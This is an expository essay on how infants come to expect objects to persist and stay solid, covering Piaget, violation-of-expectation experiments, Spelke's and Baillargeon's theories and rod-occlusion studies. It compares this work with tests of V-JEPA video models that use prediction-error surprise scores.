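# What infants expect of physical objects, and whether machines trained on video come to expect the same

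## The question, Piaget's answer and the basic terms

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects behave: that they continue to exist, hold together and block each other's way. Developmental psychologists study how infants develop it, and AI researchers now run versions of their tests on computer models trained on video. In a typical test event, a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen drops, and the ball is gone.

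An adult who sees this suspects a trick, because adults assume that a ball still exists when something blocks their view of it. The expectation that an object continues to exist when nobody can perceive it is called object permanence. Occlusion occurs when one object wholly or partly hides another behind it.

A four-month-old who sees a ball roll behind a screen could at least expect the ball to be there when the screen comes down. If she does, an empty stage should affect what she does next, for instance how long she looks. A video model doesn't look at things, but it does predict what the coming frames should contain. Once the ball has rolled out of sight, a researcher can check whether the model's prediction fits a scene with a ball better than a scene without one. When this report says that a model "expects" something, it means only that the model's prediction fits that outcome better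 than the alternative.

### Piaget's answer

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose stage theory dominated the study of infancy for much of the twentieth century, thought that young infants lack object permanence and have to build it. Piaget (1954) wrote in *The Construction Of Reality In The Child* that the idea of an object is "constructed little by little". Until then, he thought, infants experience what he called pictures, which are sights and sounds that they can recognise but that come and go without seeming to belong to anything lasting.

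Much of his evidence came from watching his own children. Willyard (2020) retells one such observation in The New York Times. In 1925 his daughter Jacqueline, seven months old, was trying to grasp a plastic duck when it slid behind a fold in the sheet. She saw it fall and did nothing. Piaget held the duck out again and, just as she was about to take it, moved it under the sheet in plain view. She still did not look for it. He saw babies begin to search for hidden toys only at about eight months.

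Piaget fitted this change into a sequence of six stages. In the first two, infants do nothing specific to an object that has vanished. In the third, they look down for a dropped toy or pull out one that is half covered, but they do not search for one that is completely covered until the fourth stage. Between 12 and 18 months, children learn to follow an object through several hiding places if they see each move, and from about 16 to 18 months they can allow for moves they did not see.

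Piaget knew that much younger infants behave as if they expect things. At two months, his son Laurent kept watching the spot by the hood of the bassinet where his father had been appearing, and Piaget wrote that the boy "obviously expects to see me reappear". He still did not count this as object permanence. He thought Laurent was only prolonging the act of looking, and might take the face for a product of that act. For Piaget, active search was the sign that a child understood the object as separate from his own actions. Much of the later argument is about whether this demanding criterion was the right one.

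His leading example was the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and the infant finds it, usually several times. The experimenter then hides the toy at a second place, B, while the infant watches, but the infant still searches at A. The finding is solid. Johnson (2020), in *Object Concept*, counts hundreds of successful replications with infants of 8 to 12 months, and Gratch and Landers (1971), in *Stage IV of Piaget's Theory of Infant's Object Concepts*, followed 13 infants from six months to about a year and saw the sequence Piaget had described. Piaget took the error to mean that the infant still thinks of the toy as the thing found at A, and not yet as one thing with a path of its own. He saw traces of the same confusion in one of his daughters at 15 months. She had just seen him in the garden, but when asked where papa was, she pointed to his office window.

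### Why a failure to search need not be a failure to expect

Searching for a hidden toy takes more than expecting it to still exist. The infant also has to remember where the toy went, plan a reach, and move one thing to get at another. According to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), the psychologist Tom Bower argued in the 1970s that young infants might fail to search because of motor limits alone. His own alternative was to watch whether infants' eyes anticipated an object's return. Other laboratories found confounds in this method or could not repeat the results, but his objection to search tests survived.

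The A-not-B error depends on many things that have little to do with object permanence, which Dunn and Bremner (2019) discuss in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. One is delay. Ten-month-olds err more when they have to wait five seconds before searching than when they can search at once, and Piaget's account does not explain why a few seconds should damage an infant's knowledge of objects. Adele Diamond noticed that infants often looked at B while reaching to A, though later studies disagree about how often this happens. She attributed the error to weak short-term memory combined with trouble suppressing a practised reach. But infants also make the error when the toy sits uncovered at B, which neither poor memory for a hidden object nor a missing belief in hidden objects can easily explain. Johnson reports that Linda Smith and her colleagues even obtained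 the error with no hidden toy at all.

The behaviour of the adult who hides the toy also affects how often infants make the error. In an experiment by Topál and colleagues, 81% of infants made it when the experimenter smiled, talked and made eye contact, compared with 48% when she sat turned away and 41% when infants could not see her. Dunn and Bremner are wary of the two lower figures because an infant who is distracted and guessing between two places will also be wrong about half the time. They tested 48 nine-month-olds in three groups, keeping the ordinary procedure and changing only where the experimenter looked. When she looked towards B, few infants searched in the wrong place. Dunn and Bremner conclude from the way infants looked to the experimenter for information that the infants had expected the toy to be where they searched. If that is right, these infants thought the toy still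 existed but were mistaken about where it was.

None of this shows that infants under eight months do have object permanence. It shows that search is a poor way to find out.

### Four principles

Most of the research is about a small set of expectations, one of which is object permanence. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) gives three principles that appear to guide young infants' reasoning about objects, and splitting one of them in two is convenient.

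Cohesion is the principle that an object holds together and moves as one bounded whole. When someone lifts a mug by its handle, the whole mug comes up and the table stays where it is.

Continuity is the principle that an object moves on a connected path, with no jumps in space or time. A toy train that enters a tunnel at one end and leaves at the other has passed through the middle. Object permanence is closely related, since a train that stopped existing inside the tunnel and then came back into existence would have a gap in its path.

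Solidity is the principle that two objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time, which is why a spoon dropped into a cup stops at the bottom. Spelke treats solidity as part of continuity, which for her requires an object's path to be unobstructed as well as continuous. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) list it separately in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Separating the two is more useful for testing, because a learner might well have one without the other.

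Contact is the principle that inanimate objects set each other in motion only by touching. A football on the grass stays still until a foot or another ball hits it. Spelke's version also requires an object to move when another object hits it. The principle does not apply to people, because one person can get another to move by calling across a room.

### Violation of expectation with infants

Psychologists test such expectations with the violation-of-expectation method, which doesn't require infants to reach for anything. They compare infants' responses to two matched events, one that violates a principle and one that is consistent with it. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) gave the method its classic form.

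The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters repeated this until each infant's looking had dropped to a level fixed in advance, a procedure called habituation. They then placed a box behind the screen, in its path, and showed two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box had been. The experimenters timed how long infants looked at each event and found that they looked longer at the impossible one.

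Habituation had already made the infants tired of the full swing, so a simple preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the possible event. In a control condition with the box out of the screen's path, the difference in looking disappeared, so the infants were not looking longer just because the swing was longer. In other experiments, infants get only a few familiarisation trials, enough to take in the parts of the scene, or none.

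When infants look longer at the impossible event, and the study has suitable controls, Margoni and colleagues infer that the infants have the expectation, applied it to this event, and detected that the outcome did not fit. "Surprise" in this literature means that detection, not a facial expression, and infants who see a violation are more likely to go still and sober than to look astonished. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the screen test with younger infants and found the effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in those who habituated quickly. That is several months before Piaget's infants began to search, though psychologists still dispute how much looking times can prove.

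### The same test for a video model

For models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. Knowing how such a model learns helps explain where the error comes from.

The network starts with random internal settings and learns from a large stock of video in which nobody has labelled the objects or explained what they do. The training program blanks out part of a clip, the network fills the gap, and the program compares the result with the original and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with more clips. Garrido and colleagues ran 90,000 rounds of 3,072 clips each, about 26 years of footage counting repeats. A network that fills gaps well must have learned some regularities, for instance that an object sliding to the left will shortly be further left. It is much less obvious that it will learn anything about an object behind a screen.

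Some models fill the gap with pixels. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, does something else, called latent prediction. It has two main parts. The encoder turns frames into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers that summarises them. The predictor takes the representation of the visible part of the clip and predicts the representation of the missing part. In symbols, with f for the encoder, p for the predictor and g for the encoder that supplies the right answers, training reduces the size of

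p(f(visible part)) − g(missing part).

Predicting representations instead of pixels helps because much of a video's detail is unpredictable and not worth predicting. No model can get every leaf of a tree right in the next frame. A model that must produce pixels is penalized for each wrong leaf, whereas an encoder can learn to leave out the leaves and keep what does allow prediction, perhaps including where things are and which way they are going. However, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same representation. To guard against this, g is a slowly updated average of the encoder's recent settings, and the training step does not adjust g directly.

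The researchers turn off learning during a test. The model gets the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The program measures the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the actual frames, then repeats this a little further along the video each time. The average of these distances is the video's surprise score, E.

A raw E is hard to interpret, because lawful events can push it up too. When an object enters the picture from the side, the error jumps although nothing impossible has happened. So the test uses matched pairs of videos, alike except for the violation. In one, the ball rolls behind the screen and comes out again; in the other it never reappears. The score for a pair is

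S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

The pair counts as correct when S is above zero, and paired accuracy is the share of correct pairs. Chance is 50%. Three invented pairs show the arithmetic:

| Pair | E(impossible) | E(possible) | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball vanishes behind a screen | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.07 | correct |
| Toy car passes through a wall | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.03 | wrong |
| Block jumps between two screens on a busy street | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 | correct |

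Paired accuracy here is two out of three, or 67%. The street scene is so hard to predict that even its possible video scores higher than the vanishing ball, so no single cut-off for "surprising" would sort these six videos correctly. Comparing the videos within each pair avoids this problem. Three pairs are too few to prove anything, because tossing a coin for each would give at least two correct answers half the time. Garrido and colleagues' test sets range from about 360 videos to about 4,000.

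Paired accuracy also does not reflect the size of S. The third pair counts as much as the first, and the gaps in real results can be small. On one set of object-permanence videos, Garrido and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.008 between scores of around 0.57. A gap that small can still be reliable if it is consistently in the same direction. But *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) plotted the error frame by frame for several V-JEPA models on a newer test, and found the curves for the possible and impossible videos so similar that a little noise could reverse the result.

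### Having an expectation and having learned it

The violation-of-expectation test bears on whether a system has an expectation, which is a separate question from where the expectation came from. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, say that a positive result is typically little evidence of how infants came by the expectation. A three-month-old who looks longer at an impossible event may have an unlearned system for representing objects, as core-knowledge theorists such as Spelke hold, or she may have learned a great deal from what she saw in those three months, of which nobody has a full record.

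Researchers know far more about a video model's history than about an infant's. They can list the videos it was trained on, and they can test the same network before training. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained networks on the simulated scenes of a test called IntPhys. These networks scored close to 50%, and the trained models did far better. They concluded that a deep learning system does not need built-in core knowledge to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics. Even if that is correct, it only shows what a network can learn from video. Infants might acquire the same expectation in some other way, or start with it.

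## Core-knowledge theories and the learning theories that oppose them

Most psychologists think that infants learn some, but not all, of what they know about objects. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, placed the possibilities along a line. At one end, a child's encounters with objects entirely shape her ability to represent them, and at the other, the ability develops without such encounters. Spelke thought that studies of infants had not yet ruled out any part of the line, but that they made the middle more plausible than either end. The main theories fall at different points on the line. They also disagree about whether an infant's expectation is a principle, a simulation or just a fading trace of what she last saw.

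### What Spelke's object system does

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, arrived at her theory by asking how people see which surfaces belong to the same object. A cluttered desk reflects light from many surfaces, and nothing in the light marks which ones belong together. Adults are helped by knowing what mugs and staplers look like, but infants lack that knowledge and need a more general way to divide up the scene. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, proposed that infants use rules about how solid bodies move.

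Under Spelke's cohesion rule, two points on visible surfaces lie on the same object only if a chain of connected points links them. Two points are connected when they are neighbours both in the view and in depth, and remain neighbours when things move. Under the converse rule, boundedness, two points lie on different objects only if no such chain exists. She later treated boundedness as part of cohesion.

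Continuity and solidity then follow, given two modest assumptions. An infant can group points into one object only if they stay connected for as long as she watches, so the points must exist for all that time. If she also represents the movement of a lasting point as unbroken, the whole object must follow a connected path. As for solidity, two objects cannot share a point, because no boundary can run between a point and itself. If she represents at most one surface point at each place, two objects cannot share a place either.

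Chains of visible points cannot show whether two visible parts are connected behind an occluder. Suppose a pencil lies behind a book with only its two ends showing, and someone slides it from side to side. If the ends belonged to two pencils, they would be moving in perfect step. According to Spelke's rule of no action at a distance, infants assume that separate objects move independently whenever the scene allows it, so they see one pencil. According to a similar rule, rigidity, they assume that moving objects keep their shape when possible.

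If the pencil lies still, the rules provide no answer, and the four-month-olds in Spelke's studies seemed to have none. The rules also fail to separate a horse from its rider. By these rules, two motionless objects that touch count as one even if their colours and shapes differ, although infants of that age can see such differences. Spelke thinks learning fills these gaps. Once a child has learned from a spoon's movement that it is one thing, she can notice that it has the same colour all over and a smooth outline, and later use colour and outline to pick out spoons that are not moving. This learning adds to the first rules without replacing them, because the child used those rules to pick out the things she learned about.

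The rules apply to surfaces in three-dimensional space, not to the flat image in the eye, and they do not require vision. Four-month-olds who held a ring in each hand under a cloth appeared to treat the rings as one object if the rings moved rigidly together, and as two if they moved separately.

*Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) extended the theory to reasoning about how objects move. Young infants' responses fitted continuity and solidity but not gravity or inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep going smoothly unless something interferes. The object system also leaves out most of an object's appearance. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw a toy duck and a shoe emerge in turn from opposite sides of a screen. They showed no sign of expecting two objects behind it, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed. Infants do expect two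 objects when there are two screens and nothing crosses the gap between them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) concludes that infants track objects by where they are and how they move, not by form or function.

The system can handle only about three objects at once. Daniel Hyde and Spelke recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults looking at dots. The signs of attention grew stronger as the number of dots rose from one to three, but not as it rose from 8 to 24, which suggests that people attended to each dot in the small sets but treated the large sets as groups. Infants showed the same difference, which is part of Spelke's case that adults still have the system.

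### What makes a system "core"

By 2022, when she published *What Babies Know*, Spelke counted the object system as one of six systems of core knowledge. The others represent places, number, the forms of living things, agents, and social beings. She thinks that a cluster of features distinguishes these systems from both perception and ordinary belief, and that a system with some of the features will probably have them all.

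A core system works from an infant's first informative encounter with the things the system represents. It runs automatically whenever the infant attends to them, and nobody can observe it by introspection. Each system has its own domain. The object system, for example, covers inanimate bodies but not animals, which can start moving by themselves. Other species share these systems, in some cases species as distant from humans as fish.

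Core systems also last into adulthood, even when they conflict with what a person believes. Adults know that the earth orbits the sun without anything touching it, which violates the contact principle. According to Spelke, their object system still applies the principle, and learning astronomy does not change this.

### The argument that infants do not learn the principles

In 1994 Spelke gave two main arguments that infants do not learn these principles. One is about the order in which expectations appear. Infants see things fall all the time, but evidence for continuity seems harder to come by, because objects enter and leave view every time an infant moves her eyes. If infants learned whatever was most obvious, they should learn about gravity before continuity.

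The experiments suggest the reverse. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found that six-month-olds expected a hidden object to take a connected, unobstructed path but did not yet expect it to move smoothly, as inertia requires. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (Kim and Spelke, 1992) tested infants with a ball rolling on a slope. Seven-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, looked longer when the ball slowed down going downhill or sped up going uphill. Spelke's explanation is that infants begin with the most reliable constraints. Objects don't always fall, since a balloon can rise, but no visible object ever stops existing in one place and resumes existing in another. Natural selection may have favoured mechanisms that supply such reliable principles.

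Infants expect objects to move continuously before they expect them to fall, but this order does not by itself show that they start with the expectation of continuity. A learner might also pick up continuity quickly, because the rule has no exceptions. If the learner keeps predicting what it will see next, every moving object in view gives it evidence for the rule. It would still have to extend the rule to objects out of view, which is much harder.

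Spelke's other argument is about how learning could begin. To learn that unsupported things fall, a child has to recognise that the thing now falling is the one that has just lost its support, so the child must already divide the scene into objects. Spelke's studies suggest that infants use the same principles to pick out objects as to reason about them. If so, infants could not learn the principles by watching objects, because they would already need the principles to pick the objects out.

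I find this convincing against the idea that infants pick out objects first and then collect facts about them. It is less convincing against the idea of a learner that starts with the whole scene and adjusts itself until it predicts well. Such a learner might come to divide scenes into objects because doing so improves its predictions. Computer models can help test whether this happens.

### Baillargeon's event categories

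Renée Baillargeon, who ran the drawbridge experiment with Spelke, agrees that infants have general principles, but she has concentrated on cases where they don't seem to use them. For example, infants are often not surprised when a tall object disappears completely into a short container, though they should be if they expect objects to be continuous and solid. Baillargeon (2001) proposed a way to reconcile Spelke's claim with infants' failures to detect such conspicuous violations.

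On her account, infants sort what they see into event categories, such as occlusion (one thing goes behind another), containment (one thing goes into another), covering, collision and support. In each category they begin with an all-or-none idea, for instance that an object behind a screen is out of sight. They then add variables that make their predictions more accurate. One such variable is height, since a tall object sticks out above a low screen.

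Infants add the variables to each category of event separately. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon found in 2001 that infants take height into account at about four and a half months when an object goes behind something, but not until about seven and a half months when it goes inside something. The two events look almost the same to the infant.

Baillargeon explains the three-month gap by what infants include when they represent an event. A six-month-old who watches a tall object go into a container represents one thing going inside another, but not their heights. Nothing in that representation violates a principle, so she is not surprised. At eight months she includes the heights and can detect a violation of the principle she had all along.

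Infants add variables through what Baillargeon calls explanation-based learning. An infant notices that events she took to be alike turn out differently, such as when an object remains partly visible in one container but disappears in another. She looks for a condition that accounts for the difference and finds that it is the container's height. She then draws on her knowledge that objects are solid and keep their size to explain why an object taller than its container must stick out. With that explanation, she can apply the rule to new containers after only a few examples, whereas a learner that merely collected correlations would need many.

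To test whether explanations help infants learn, Su-hua Wang and Baillargeon tried in 2008 to teach nine-month-olds about height in covering events. After watching a few teaching events, the infants detected a height violation about three months earlier than infants normally do. The teaching failed when the experimenters changed the events so that infants could not see contrasting outcomes, or could not find or explain the condition that produced them. This is good evidence that explanations help infants learn, but it does not show where the knowledge behind the explanations comes from, because a nine-month-old has had plenty of time to learn that objects are solid.

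In *Innate Ideas Revisited* (2008), Baillargeon argued that Spelke's principles of continuity and cohesion both follow from a single principle of persistence, under which objects continue to exist, hold together, and keep their size, shape and colour. The two accounts differ when a red ball goes behind a narrow screen and a green ball comes out. Spelke's object system does not track colour, so an infant who finds this odd must be using something she has learned. For Baillargeon, the change violates a principle the infant has always had, and she will notice the violation if she included the colour in her representation of the ball. Getting a young infant to attend to the colour should therefore be enough to make the change surprising.

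### Physics by simulation

Spelke and Baillargeon describe which expectations infants have but say less about the computation that produces them. One hypothesis about that computation comes from video games. Many games contain a physics engine, a program that takes a list of the objects in a scene, with the size, rough shape, mass, position and motion of each, and calculates where they will all be a fraction of a second later. It then repeats this for each following fraction of a second.

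Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people understand physical scenes by running a rough simulation of this kind. They tested the idea with a model that estimated the stability of block towers. Because people do not see exactly where each block is, the model simulated each tower many times from slightly different starting positions and averaged how much of it fell. Its estimates agreed closely with the judgements of adults looking at the same towers.

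In 2017 Tomer Ullman, Spelke, Battaglia and Tenenbaum suggested that infants' object knowledge might also work like a game engine. That would fit some of the gaps in what infants know. To work out where a toy duck is going, an engine needs the duck's position and approximate size, but not its colour or the shape of its bill. A separate graphics program handles those details.

An infant could run such an engine forwards to predict where a hidden ball will be. She could also use it to infer what she cannot see, by Bayes' rule:

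P(scene | what she sees) ∝ P(what she sees | scene) × P(scene).

For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and does not come out. A simulation with a block behind the screen reproduces this, so a hidden block becomes a likely explanation. If the screen then drops and reveals neither ball nor block, hardly any simulation produces what the infant sees. The scene therefore has a very low probability, which this account equates with surprise. Researchers have built working models of this kind, such as ADEPT. Other models, such as PLATO, learn how objects move but are given the division of the scene into objects.

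The hypothesis does not explain where the engine comes from. Spelke has offered a guess, which is so far only an analogy with fetal mice. Before a mouse has seen anything, cells in its retina produce waves of activity that resemble the visual flow an animal gets from moving forwards. Something similar might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding, and so prepare an infant for the first objects she sees.

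### A network that learns to keep track of a hidden ball

Yuko Munakata, James McClelland, Mark Johnson and Robert Siegler argued in 1997 that infants might not need principles. In their view, an infant's memory of a hidden object can be stronger or weaker, and some tasks need a stronger memory than others, so it is a mistake to ask whether she "has" object permanence. They built a small neural network to show how such a memory could develop.

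The network received a simple description of a scene in which a screen moved in front of a ball and away again. At each step, input units registered what was visible at each position. They passed activity to a layer of internal units, which fed a set of output units that predicted the next input. The internal units also fed back into themselves, so their activity at one step affected their activity at the next. In outline:

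h(t) = s(W·x(t) + R·h(t−1))

predicted x(t+1) = s(V·h(t))

Here x is the input, h is the activity of the internal units, and s squeezes each total into a fixed range. W, R and V are the connection strengths, which training adjusted after each step to reduce the prediction error.

While the screen covers the ball, x contains no sign of it. Any information the network retains about the ball must be in h, and the feedback connections R must carry that information from one step to the next. At first they do this badly, and the network predicts much the same thing whether or not there was a ball. When the screen moves away and the ball reappears, a network that has lost the information makes an error. Training therefore strengthens the connections that help preserve the information.

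Munakata and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions differed between events with a hidden ball and matched events with no ball. The difference grew gradually with training and was smaller when the ball stayed hidden longer. The second result fits the effect of delay on the A-not-B error.

They then added a separate output for reaching, which learned later and more slowly than the one for looking because young infants get little practice at reaching. Both outputs drew on the same internal memory. A weak memory was enough to affect looking, but reaching needed a stronger one. The network reproduced the gap between looking-time results and Piaget's search results without any principle about objects or any special difficulty in planning a reach.

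The network's world was tiny, however. Its input was a description of what was where instead of an image, so it did not have to solve Spelke's problem of dividing a scene into objects. Learning to expect a particular ball behind a particular screen is also much less than expecting objects in general to persist. Still, the network shows that prediction alone can produce a memory for something hidden. V-JEPA and similar models also learn by prediction, but from real video and on a far larger scale.

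Esther Thelen and Linda Smith had gone further in 1994. According to their dynamic-systems theory, what an infant does at any moment depends on everything acting on her, including what she sees, what she has just done and how she is sitting. They saw no need to credit her with a stored concept of an object that her behaviour expresses well or badly. Their strongest evidence is the A-not-B error. On their account, each reach to A leaves a memory that makes the next reach more likely to go there too. Infants make the error less often if someone stands them up between the A and B trials, which changes how the reach feels. The theory explains looking-time results less well, because in those experiments infants respond to events they have never acted on.

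### Innate content and innate machinery

None of these opponents thinks that infants start with nothing. Munakata's network had feedback connections before it received any input, and without them it could not have learned to remember a hidden ball. There are therefore two kinds of nativism. Content nativism is the view that infants have unlearned representations of the world, such as a representation of objects as solid. Architectural nativism is the view that only the learning machinery is unlearned: how the parts connect, how experience changes the connections, and when each part matures. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues defended a largely architectural view in 1996. They doubted that genes could specify the cortex's connections in enough detail to produce innate content.

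Baillargeon has held views on both sides of this distinction. In the early 1990s she suggested that infants are born with specialised ways of learning about objects, not beliefs about them, and in 1998 Spelke still listed her among researchers who leaned towards empiricism. Her later principle of persistence, if it is innate, is a belief about objects and so counts as content.

The untrained networks that Garrido and colleagues tested had an architecture but no working expectations about objects, and they scored close to chance. Still, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of nativism. Every learner has an inductive bias, meaning whatever besides its data makes it favour some generalisations over others. A network designed to describe every scene as a set of separate objects has a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects, but not that they are solid. Spelke's argument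 about how learning begins may require only a bias of this kind, in which case it would not show that expectations of solidity and contact are innate as well.

### The 2024 exchange over *What Babies Know*

In 2024, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Spelke's summary of her book with 25 commentaries. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) wrote that many commentators wanted more innate structure than she had proposed, while three thought she had proposed too much. Some of the sharpest disagreements were about what kind of thing core knowledge is.

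In 1988 Spelke classed infants' knowledge of objects as thought. Brian Scholl, who studies adult perception at Yale, argues in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (2024) that it may simply be part of vision. His evidence is that adults' visual tracking obeys many of the same constraints. For example, adults have trouble tracking things that do not hold together, and infants lose track of how much cracker there is if someone breaks one in two. Spelke had objected that core knowledge outlasts momentary perception, but Scholl replies that adults' visual representations of objects can survive interruptions of at least eight seconds. If he is right, infants see objects as solid and lasting, and an infant who looks longer when a ball passes through a wall has not reasoned about it.

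Scholl also points out that the physics-engine proposal does not settle whether physical judgements come from vision or from thought. People can use arbitrary facts in these judgements, such as that blocks of a certain colour are heavy, and this flexibility is more typical of thought.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, objected that there are only two kinds of system, perceptual and conceptual, and that core knowledge is perceptual because its representations are image-like. Spelke answered that core knowledge differs from both perception and belief. In her view, it does not change with experience, never becomes conscious, and probably depends on evolutionarily old structures below the cortex. She added that finding one's way or understanding social relationships requires lasting memories of things that are out of sight. Those examples concern places and people, so they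 do not count against Scholl's view of objects, and Spelke had granted in her book that his view had some truth in it.

Kaicher, Conti and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?* whether the core systems form a real category. Other abilities share most of the core systems' features. One is categorical perception, the tendency to perceive a continuous range, such as the colours of a rainbow, as a few distinct kinds. Spelke agrees that it is automatic and unconscious, but she excludes it from core knowledge because it works across domains and makes perception more efficient without supplying knowledge about anything in particular.

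The list of core systems has also grown. Spelke and Kinzler counted four in *Core Knowledge* (2007), the 2022 book has six, and nine of the commentators proposed additions. A growing list is normal in science, but it makes a clear test for what belongs on the list more important.

Liu and Xu questioned whether core knowledge is as fixed as Spelke claims. They found that preschool children develop beliefs that conflict with it, and argued that children can revise all the core systems, though the object and number systems less readily than the social ones. Spelke replies that the beliefs change while the core stays the same. This is possible but hard to test, because one can always attribute a change in behaviour to the beliefs. A direct measure of the core system would help. Spelke writes that, to her knowledge, nobody has yet imaged activity below the cortex in infants or chicks during the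 relevant tasks.

Two of the commentators, the psychologists Moore and Lewkowicz, also complained that Spelke's summary did not define learning, and proposed "functional changes that result from experiences". Spelke finds this too broad, since a concussion from a fall can change how someone's mind works without being a case of learning. She calls a system learned if informative encounters with the things it represents have shaped it, and innate if it already works at the infant's first effective informational encounters with those things.

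If spontaneous activity in a fetus's brain helps to build the object system, Spelke would still call the system innate, because the fetus has not yet encountered any objects. Developmental-systems theorists such as Moore and Lewkowicz regard that activity as one more experience, and they think the word "innate" discourages people from studying how the activity works. They argue that an ability's presence at birth does not explain how it developed. They also want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments rule it out. Spelke considers this standard impossible to meet, because a living animal always receives some stimulation that no experiment can remove, such as its own heartbeat.

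When Spelke calls a system "innate", she means that infants did not acquire it by observing objects. The critics are right that this does not explain how the system develops. But for a comparison with video models, learning by observation is the explanation that matters most, because observing is the only way those models could acquire the system.

### What the theories predict

Newborns see poorly, so they may not offer the best test. Spelke points out that two-month-olds who fail to perceive a partly hidden object as a single whole can succeed when the display makes its motion easier to detect. A newborn's failure may therefore reflect poor vision, though a success is harder to explain with a learning theory. Raising animals with altered visual experience can provide stronger evidence, because the experimenter controls what they could have learned. Some of the predictions below follow from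 the theories, but their proponents have not spelled them out.

| Theory | Newborns | Altered visual experience | Order of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelke's core knowledge | The object system works, though poor vision may mask it | Little effect on the core principles | Continuity and solidity before gravity and inertia |
| Baillargeon's persistence and event categories | The principle applies to the few features infants represent | Little effect on the principle, but variables come earlier or later | Variable by variable, separately in each event category |
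| Probabilistic simulation | Depends on whether the engine is innate | Depends on whether the engine is innate | Expectations that use the same part of the engine appear together |
| Munakata's prediction network | No expectation about hidden objects | Large effect if objects never reappear after being hidden | Gradual: short delays before long ones, looking before reaching |
| Dynamic systems | Depends on the task and the infant's state | Depends on what the infant has seen and done | No fixed order across tasks |

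## Looking-time experiments on object boundaries, hidden objects and paths

An infant has to see a scene as made of objects before she can expect a hidden object to persist. Researchers test this mostly with partly hidden objects. An infant who sees whole objects should respond to these differently from one who sees only patches of surface.

### A rod behind a block

The standard test comes from Kellman and Spelke's *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). The study tested 32 infants of about four months, half of whom watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. When an infant's looking had dropped by half, the experimenters took the block away and alternated two moving displays. One showed a complete rod, and the other showed only the parts the infant had already seen, two short rods with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had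 perceived only the visible pieces should have found the broken rod familiar and the complete one new.

The infants looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod when it first appeared than they had looked on their last habituation trial, but only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod. The other 16 infants had habituated to a display in which the top of the rod moved and the bottom stayed still, which adults do not see as one rod. Their looking time rose by about eight seconds for either test display, so a general preference for broken rods does not explain the first group's result. By the second pair of test trials, the first group no longer looked reliably longer at the broken rod.

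When the rod stood still, infants gave no sign of seeing it as whole. After habituating to a motionless rod behind the block, they looked slightly longer at both test rods, by 3.5 seconds for the complete one and 4.6 for the broken one. To check whether infants had ignored the rod and looked only at the block, Kellman and Spelke tested another group with two rod pieces whose gap was larger than the block. Infants who had seen the partly hidden rod now looked longer at the pieces than at the complete rod. So they had noticed the visible ends and had not seen them as stopping at the edge of the block. Kellman and Spelke compare this to how adults perceive the space behind their own heads, as continuing but not in any definite way.

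These results were hard to reconcile with two older theories. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century thought that the nervous system automatically favours simple, regular shapes. On that theory, infants should have seen the motionless rod as one complete object, because its ends had the same colour and lined up. Piaget thought that infants build up their idea of objects by acting on them, but four-month-olds have barely begun to reach.

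Kellman and Spelke had found that infants would unite a rod end and a very different shape if the two moved together, but later work suggested that motion is less decisive. Johnson and Aslin (1996), in *Perception of object unity in young infants*, habituated 128 four-month-olds to rod pieces that always moved together, but varied the background and the angle of the pieces. The infants looked longer at the broken rod when the pieces lined up in front of a dotted background. With a plain background, they showed no preference. When the pieces were angled so that no smooth curve could join them, infants looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two objects. Spelke's rule that infants unite surfaces that move together is therefore incomplete, because infants also use alignment and may need the dots to tell which surface is in front.

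### Newborns and two-month-olds

Alan Slater and colleagues gave the moving-rod test to newborns in 1990. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, the reverse of what four-month-olds do, which suggests that they had seen two pieces. They may not have noticed that the rod was further away than the block, so Slater, Scott Johnson, Kellman and Spelke increased the distance between the two in 1994. Newborns still looked longer at the complete rod. In a further study, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) considered that what is visible may dominate perception at birth, and that the displays may lack information newborns can use.

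Two-month-olds fall in between. Johnson and José Náñez found in 1995 that they looked about equally at the two rods. Johnson and Richard Aslin then made more of the rod visible by using a shorter block or by cutting one or two gaps in the block. With each of these three changes, two-month-olds looked longer at the broken rod. This is the evidence behind Spelke's point that poor vision can hide young infants' abilities. Bulf's doctoral thesis, which reviews this work, also describes a study of one-month-olds by Kawabata and colleagues. Those infants saw stripes as continuing behind a bar if the stripes were broad and the bar was narrow, but not if the stripes were finer or the bar was wider.

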